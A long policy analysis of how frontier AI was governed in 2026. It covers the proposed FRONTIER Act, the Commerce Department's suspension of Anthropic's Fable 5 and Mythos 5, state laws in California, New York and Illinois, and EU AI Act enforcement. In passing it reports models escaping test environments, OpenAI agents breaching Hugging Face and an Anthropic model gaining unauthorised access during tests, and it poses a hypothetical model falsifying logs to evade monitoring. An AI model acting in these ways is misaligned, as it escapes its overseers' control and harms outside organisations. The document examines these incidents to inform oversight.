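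The bill has its own weaknesses. It asks assessors whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a lenient standard for a very profitable technology. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, a model promises benefits worth $100 billion and carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $5 trillion, or $50 billion, so the model passes. The Under Secretary could also raise the 10²⁶ threshold, but only Congress could lower it. Dangerous models may fall below the threshold as developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation.

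Each very large developer would choose its own assessor, which gives assessors a reason to please their clients. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules. An assessor could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, views the arrangement favourably and notes that the assessor's report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have it softened before the government sees it.

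The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September, and there is no sign of a vote since. The June draft never got past the discussion stage. If the bill has not passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Should testing be voluntary?

Defenders of the present policy can argue that it already works. CAISI obtained access to the models of five leading developers without waiting for Congress, which has debated AI for years without passing a frontier law. Officials can also change a voluntary test within weeks when models gain new abilities. Companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator that could fine them for what it learns. BGR calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point but concedes that some will dislike the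 length of the review.

Developers may also find voluntary rules hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray expects that wide participation could turn the framework into a standard that companies feel they must meet, since a developer that stays out could face informal pressure and a worse reputation. The government is also a large customer, and the Fable 5 suspension showed that it can act against a developer in other ways.

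This kind of pressure depends on who applies it and to whom. A company in favour with the White House might skip a review without consequences while a rival could not. Two groups that disagree about how much regulation there should be both object to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, more arbitrary than anything Biden had done. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only tech companies know what is in it.

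Supporters of legal requirements also doubt that companies will keep cooperating once it hurts their business. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the June order could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The first is the most serious, because a developer that suspects its own model will do badly has the most to gain by staying out. The leading companies have agreed to take part so far, which is evidence against this concern. But a month's delay hurts a company more when a competitor is about to launch, and no outsider knows how any of these companies behaved the last time they were in that position.

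Trahan argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin cites a model's escape from its developer's test environment that same week as the kind of incident that should not be kept private. In return, the sponsors offer companies one national standard in place of fifty. This could improve safety by extending duties to developers across the country, but a weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws would leave the public worse off.

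There is a stronger case for a statute that requires testing but lets officials decide what the tests contain. This would keep most of the flexibility that defenders of the voluntary system value, because CAISI or the NSA could still change a benchmark without a vote in Congress. Some companies might become less candid, which is a real drawback. But their candour is of little use in the most important cases if they can withdraw from testing whenever the results look bad.

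### Duty, testing and durability

Federal policy fails on binding duties because no federal rule requires a developer to test for catastrophic capabilities, publish a safety framework or report a loss of control. Biden's order had required developers to provide some of this information, so federal law now requires less of them than it did in 2024, although the models are far more capable.

The record on testing is better. American officials get access to unreleased models from the world's leading developers, which few other governments have. If CAISI and the NSA test well and companies act on what they find, this could prevent a catastrophe without any law. The evidence for that is thin because so little of it is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar complaint about powerful AI, objecting to accepting its outputs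 on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

Federal AI rules have lasted poorly, and institutions somewhat better. The reporting duties ended in a day, while the testing body survived a change of party and name and went on to sign agreements with more companies. The Trump administration took office promising to remove Biden's constraints, but within seventeen months it was asking for early access to frontier models, apparently because it had begun to worry about their hacking abilities. That suggests a future president of either party would want some testing too. But a later president could revoke the June order just as Trump revoked Biden's, and the companies' agreements last only as long as both sides want them.

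## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence under export law for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for all users.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against helping hackers, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few members of Project Glasswing could use it, to find and fix software weaknesses. Glasswing began in April with an earlier Mythos model and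 grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

The US and UK governments both examined Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the two governments, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release.

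Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards, and the government learned of it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic maintains that the weakness was narrow and exposed no abilities that less capable models lacked.

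Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including the company's own foreign staff in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for Americans too.

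Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

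As conditions for the withdrawal of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company did not meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

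### OpenAI's Sol

OpenAI restricted a model's release without needing a letter. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, to about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the government had asked for the limit. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names of partners and officials gave feedback on them. OpenAI's own tests had put Sol below the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In those tests, Sol found bugs in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

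CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and Sol went on general release on July 9. When a source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI approval, a White House official objected, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

That may be legally accurate. But OpenAI had just watched the government take its main competitor's best models off the market when it agreed to limits that it said should not become the long-term default. Quartz (2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed continuing talks about the government taking an equity stake in the company. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial reason to clear OpenAI's models quickly and delay those of its competitors.

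### An export rule applied to a chatbot

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for exports it could otherwise make without one. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

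The letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, through the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Lawyers doubted that using a chatbot resembles receiving a chip design. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power.

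Commerce could answer that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

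The letter's scope was also a problem, because Commerce cited a regulation about the military intelligence services of particular countries but required a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce may also have skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask whether the department had followed those steps (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

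Some lawyers thought the order could survive a legal challenge. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop controlled items. But the letter named the models, not their answers, and did not identify the relevant controlled items.

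No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore send another letter on the same legal theory, and the recipient would have to decide whether to obey without knowing if the order is lawful.

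### A power without rules

On a favourable reading, the United States passed a test that most of the rich countries in Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's assessment fail. The government got a company valued at more than $900 billion to take down a very widely used model in one evening. The company then strengthened its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to future models. A regulator that had to hold hearings first might have taken months, which could be too long if a model were helping people attack hospitals or power grids.

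The power has limits, though. The order applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost the models because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified nationality could have kept selling to Americans under the same order, and an American user is as capable of causing a catastrophe as a foreign one. Export law is also poorly suited to addressing loss of control, since a model can act against its developer's intentions on the developer's own servers without any export. The shutdown worked only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

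On the less favourable reading, officials acted without a purpose-written statute, published criteria or a clear route of appeal. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The House members had to ask what evidence Commerce relied on, what would persuade it to lift the order, who would decide, and whether unrestricted models had the same ability. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, calls the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

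The missing criteria matter more because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect the government of singling Anthropic out. The limits on OpenAI's Sol two weeks later count against that suspicion, since OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. The government threatened Anthropic with prosecution but made only a polite request to OpenAI, though Anthropic had reportedly already refused such a request. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated the two companies' models equally.

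It is also unclear whether the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, the suspension took a good tool from people defending their networks, while attackers could get the same help from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. If Anthropic is wrong, two governments that had just examined the model missed a serious weakness. Either case would suggest a problem with how the US government connects its tests to its decisions.

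The two readings are compatible. The US government can stop the release of a closed American model, and nobody outside it can predict when it will. Such unpredictable power is better than none for preventing a catastrophe, but a government that can act on any grounds can also spare a developer it likes. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute.

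### What allies could use

The order treated Britain and China alike. The UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. The EU had been offered access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British government reportedly asked for an exemption, but a source quoted in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* gave the request "zero chance". US officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the order for the whole world than for Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

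President Macron took up the question at the G7 summit in France, where leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" in allied countries use the most advanced models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the discussion was inconclusive.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General public | A few Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
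| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody outside Anthropic | Not yet released |
| June 26 | Nobody | More than 100 listed US institutions | About 20 vetted partners |
| July 1 | General public worldwide | Listed US institutions | Vetted partners |
| July 9 | General public worldwide | Still only US organisations | General public |

The table shows no allied government regaining access to a model because it was an ally. The June 26 letter exempted foreign employees of the listed American institutions, and its published wording does not distinguish between nationalities. A foreigner working for a listed US company could therefore use Mythos 5 before any allied government could. Semafor reports that US officials had also worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, so being based in an allied country was not enough to make an organisation trusted.

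Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. The evidence supports him, since American customers lost both models on the same evening and parts of the NSA later lost Mythos 5. Washington seems to have given little thought to allies. But such indifference weakens the argument that allied states will govern frontier AI well together. The allies had no part in the decisions to suspend or restore the models, and those with their own safety institutes could not study the models while the order lasted.

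Some allies now want to depend less on American models. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". RUSI notes that a group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and expects other countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If these plans succeed, more states will host frontier AI, and the US Commerce Department will be able to stop fewer of the models in use by sending a letter.

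## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three states' frontier AI laws rely on disclosure and do not let officials block an unsafe deployment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws' common provisions under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois lawmakers said the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

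### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

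The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
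- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Those three cover the main ways a catastrophe could happen. But the single-incident rule leaves out harm that accumulates across incidents, such as a hundred separate cyberattacks costing $20 million each. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages internal use of its models. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model.

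Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Unlike release rules, this duty covers models that a company's own staff and agents are using before public release.

SB 53's whistleblower section protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they take concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not when they leak to a journalist. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

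California's SB 53 does not require audits. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only large developers face these fines, even though smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws also place duties on smaller developers without fining them for violations.

### New York's RAISE Act

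Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment replacing most of it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and framework duty almost word for word, though New York developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

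Incident reports are due within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that these fines are lower than originally proposed, and that the final law leaves out whistleblower protection and outside audits.

New York goes further than California in two respects. Its new office can write its own rules, including extra reporting duties, and developers pay the office's running costs. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no safety grounds for refusing it, so the requirement falls short of a licence. The fine for failing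 to file is $1,000 a day.

### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, and its fines match New York's. Whistleblowers get protection similar to California's, but without the rule on burden of proof. Incident reporting and a filing requirement like New York's begin on January 1, 2027. Developers have until January 1, 2028 to adopt a framework.

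From that date Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of each large developer, which the other two states do not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference between the laws. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy.

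*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits check companies against their own standards. An auditor could therefore approve a company that faithfully follows a weak framework. The technology industry lobbied fiercely against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in.

### A serious incident on day 0

Suppose a large developer operates in all three states in 2028, when every duty is in force. On day 0, its staff discover that a model they use internally has been falsifying its activity logs to escape monitoring. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. That makes it a "critical safety incident" in all three states, even though nobody has been hurt.

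| State | Who receives the report | Deadline | If death or serious injury is imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Day 15 | An appropriate authority, such as the police, by day 1 |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Day 3 | The same |
| Illinois | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | Day 3 | The same |

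The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. If the same incident happened in December 2026, only California would require a report.

None of the three statutes lets officials order the company to stop using the model, delay its release, submit it to a government test or repair the fault. The company also doesn't have to tell the public, because the reports are exempt from public-records laws. If the company had promised in its own framework to suspend a model that deceived its monitors, continuing to use the model would be a violation, and the attorney general could seek a fine. Without that promise, the company could file three reports and keep using the model.

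The three laws treat theft even more leniently. They count unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a company finds that a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights, it need not report the theft under that heading until someone is hurt, by which time the thief may have had months to remove the safeguards. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which covers the theft itself, officials' best chance of hearing about a theft early may be a report from a covered employee in California or Illinois who believes that the theft creates a specific and substantial danger.

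The threshold for reporting misbehaviour by models is also high. OpenAI's agents behaved alarmingly when they shared exploits and breached Hugging Face. But without injuries or enormous losses, such an incident is reportable only if the agents deceived their developer to get around its controls and thereby showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes the first judgment on both points.

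### Enforcement and the federal lawsuits

Of the three attorneys general, only California's has had a frontier law to enforce in 2026. California's first anonymised totals of incident reports and employee complaints are due from January 1, 2027. New York's incident totals are due a year later, and Illinois' a year after that. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a November Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

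Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions.

The federal government has gone to court against other state AI laws. Following President Trump's December 2025 order, the attorney general created a task force for such cases on January 9 in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, its first intervention against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

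Colorado's law required companies to disclose and prevent discrimination by algorithms used in areas such as mortgage lending and hiring. xAI argued that it violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department objected that the law made an exception for algorithms that discriminate to increase diversity.

Colorado gave up the disputed provisions of its AI law before any court had ruled on whether they were constitutional. Its attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted one on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the order shields companies from penalties until two weeks after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *Colorado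 Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that a federal proposal in July still used the old law as an example of what was wrong with state regulation, although it had already been replaced.

In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case settles much about the frontier laws. The law firm Akerman views Colorado's statute as an attempt to prescribe what developers' models output, and contrasts it with the Illinois law, which requires developers to disclose their safety plans.

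A closer parallel is xAI's suit against a California law on disclosing training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that the law is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". If courts recognize a broad right for companies to refuse such disclosures, SB 53 could be vulnerable too, though the argument is weaker there because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets.

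SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. Federal officials and a willing company could therefore displace parts of it without a constitutional argument or a vote in Congress.

### What disclosure can prevent

Critics can argue that if a law requires only what companies already do, it should not change their conduct or the risk. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, and New York's legislators repeated the point in their own findings. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". CSIS found that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed.

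But according to the same findings, some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The law also penalizes developers that stop following their own safety frameworks. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test for help with biological weapons before every release. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer skips the tests and then publishes a statement that it followed its framework. Breaking a voluntary pledge would risk embarrassment, but under SB 53 the broken framework and the false statement are each punishable by up to $1 million.

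That is a real improvement, though the fines are small. Even for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is less than one day's revenue. The laws may have a bigger effect inside the company. A safety researcher told to skip a test can answer that skipping it is illegal and, if managers insist, can report them to the attorney general with whistleblower protection in California or Illinois.

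Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53's catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The law's text doesn't support this. It requires companies to describe their precautions, follow them and be truthful about them, but it sets no minimum level of care. A company that openly accepts a high risk of catastrophe can comply. Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own promises, its lawyers also have a reason to keep them vague.

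Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. The main limitation of all three laws is that disclosure doesn't give everyone at risk a choice. An investor who dislikes what a company discloses can decline to buy its shares, but someone infected with a pathogen made with a model's help couldn't opt out of the risk, and customers may be happy with a model that endangers other people.

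These laws probably lower catastrophic risk a little, mainly by making it harder for developers to abandon their own precautions quietly. The laws would do more if officials acted on what they learned. All three states are allowed to share incident reports with the federal government, which showed in June that it can force a model offline. But they don't have to share the reports, and federal agencies don't have to act on them.

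## The EU's rules for the most capable models, and Mistral

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the three American state laws. It requires developers to reduce severe risks as well as describe them, and it lets a regulator have a model taken off the market. That regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Most of the frontier developers the office supervises are American. The leading European one is Mistral, a Paris company that has published the weights of many of its models.

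### Models with "systemic risk"

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread at scale because of what the most capable models can do. This is broader than catastrophic risk, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks.

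The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the legal text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will pass it, so the AI Office should hear of some models while they are still in training.

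Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The second duty prohibits developers from openly accepting a high risk of catastrophe, which California's law allows. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

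The EU can also impose much larger fines than California. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation.

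### The Code of Practice, step by step

The four duties are brief and don't specify what a developer must do to meet them. Independent experts therefore wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and later endorsed. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* stresses that the Code adds no legal obligations. It gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's obligations. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to those with systemic risk and sets out the following steps for their developers.

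1. **Write a safety framework.** The developer sends it to the AI Office and reviews it at least once a year.
2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others.
3. **Analyse them.** This means testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.
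4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the results with risk levels that it set in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must reduce the risk or hold the model back.
5. **Add safeguards.** These cover both the model's behaviour and the security of its weights, including against the company's own staff.
6. **Report to the AI Office.** A model report, setting out the tests and the reasons for going ahead, is normally due by the time the model goes on the market.
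7. **Keep watching.** After release the developer monitors the model, updates the report and tells the AI Office about serious incidents.

The deadline for a first incident report is 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious injury or damage to property. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, as does a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. A developer that found a foreign intelligence service had taken its weights would have 5 days to report it to Brussels, whereas the three American states would not require a report of the theft until someone was hurt. If a model falsified its activity logs inside the company, all three states could require a report, but the European definition of a serious incident requires harm that has already happened,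 so the developer might only have to revise its risk assessment.

Step 4 is the weakest because the developer chooses the risk levels, judges whether the model meets them, and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), two members of the European Parliament, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results for itself.

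Under the Code, developers also have to disclose much less to the public than to the regulator. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to deal with systemic risk. California law requires large developers to post their safety frameworks, but people in France may be unable to read Mistral's and have to trust that the AI Office has done so.

### Who signed

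The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories and one partial one.

| What they signed | Developers |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, among others |

Developers that do not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Article 55 requires them to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

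The table lends some support to the view that allied developers are more careful. Every leading American company except Meta accepted the safety chapter, and none of the four leading Chinese companies did. But signing is the easiest choice for a company that already writes safety frameworks and sells heavily in Europe. Chinese developers may have stayed out because they take fewer precautions or because European revenue matters little to them, and the list of signatories doesn't show which.

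### Four months of enforcement

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission document, calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice and says this will not change in August. If the dialogues are not enough, the AI Office can demand information, require access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

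The AI Office began with the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. It sent the first requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler adds that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

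The AI Office has pressed hardest on loss of control. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the Commission asked the two companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk notes that in November the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

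Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the Commission's request for information an investigation, but such a request comes before an investigation, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It has not announced any fines or taken any models off the market.

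The European procedure looks slow compared with the American one, which took Fable 5 offline within hours. But it has advantages that the American one lacked, because a statute sets out the grounds for acting and a company knows which rule it may have broken. No one knows whether it can also work quickly in an emergency.

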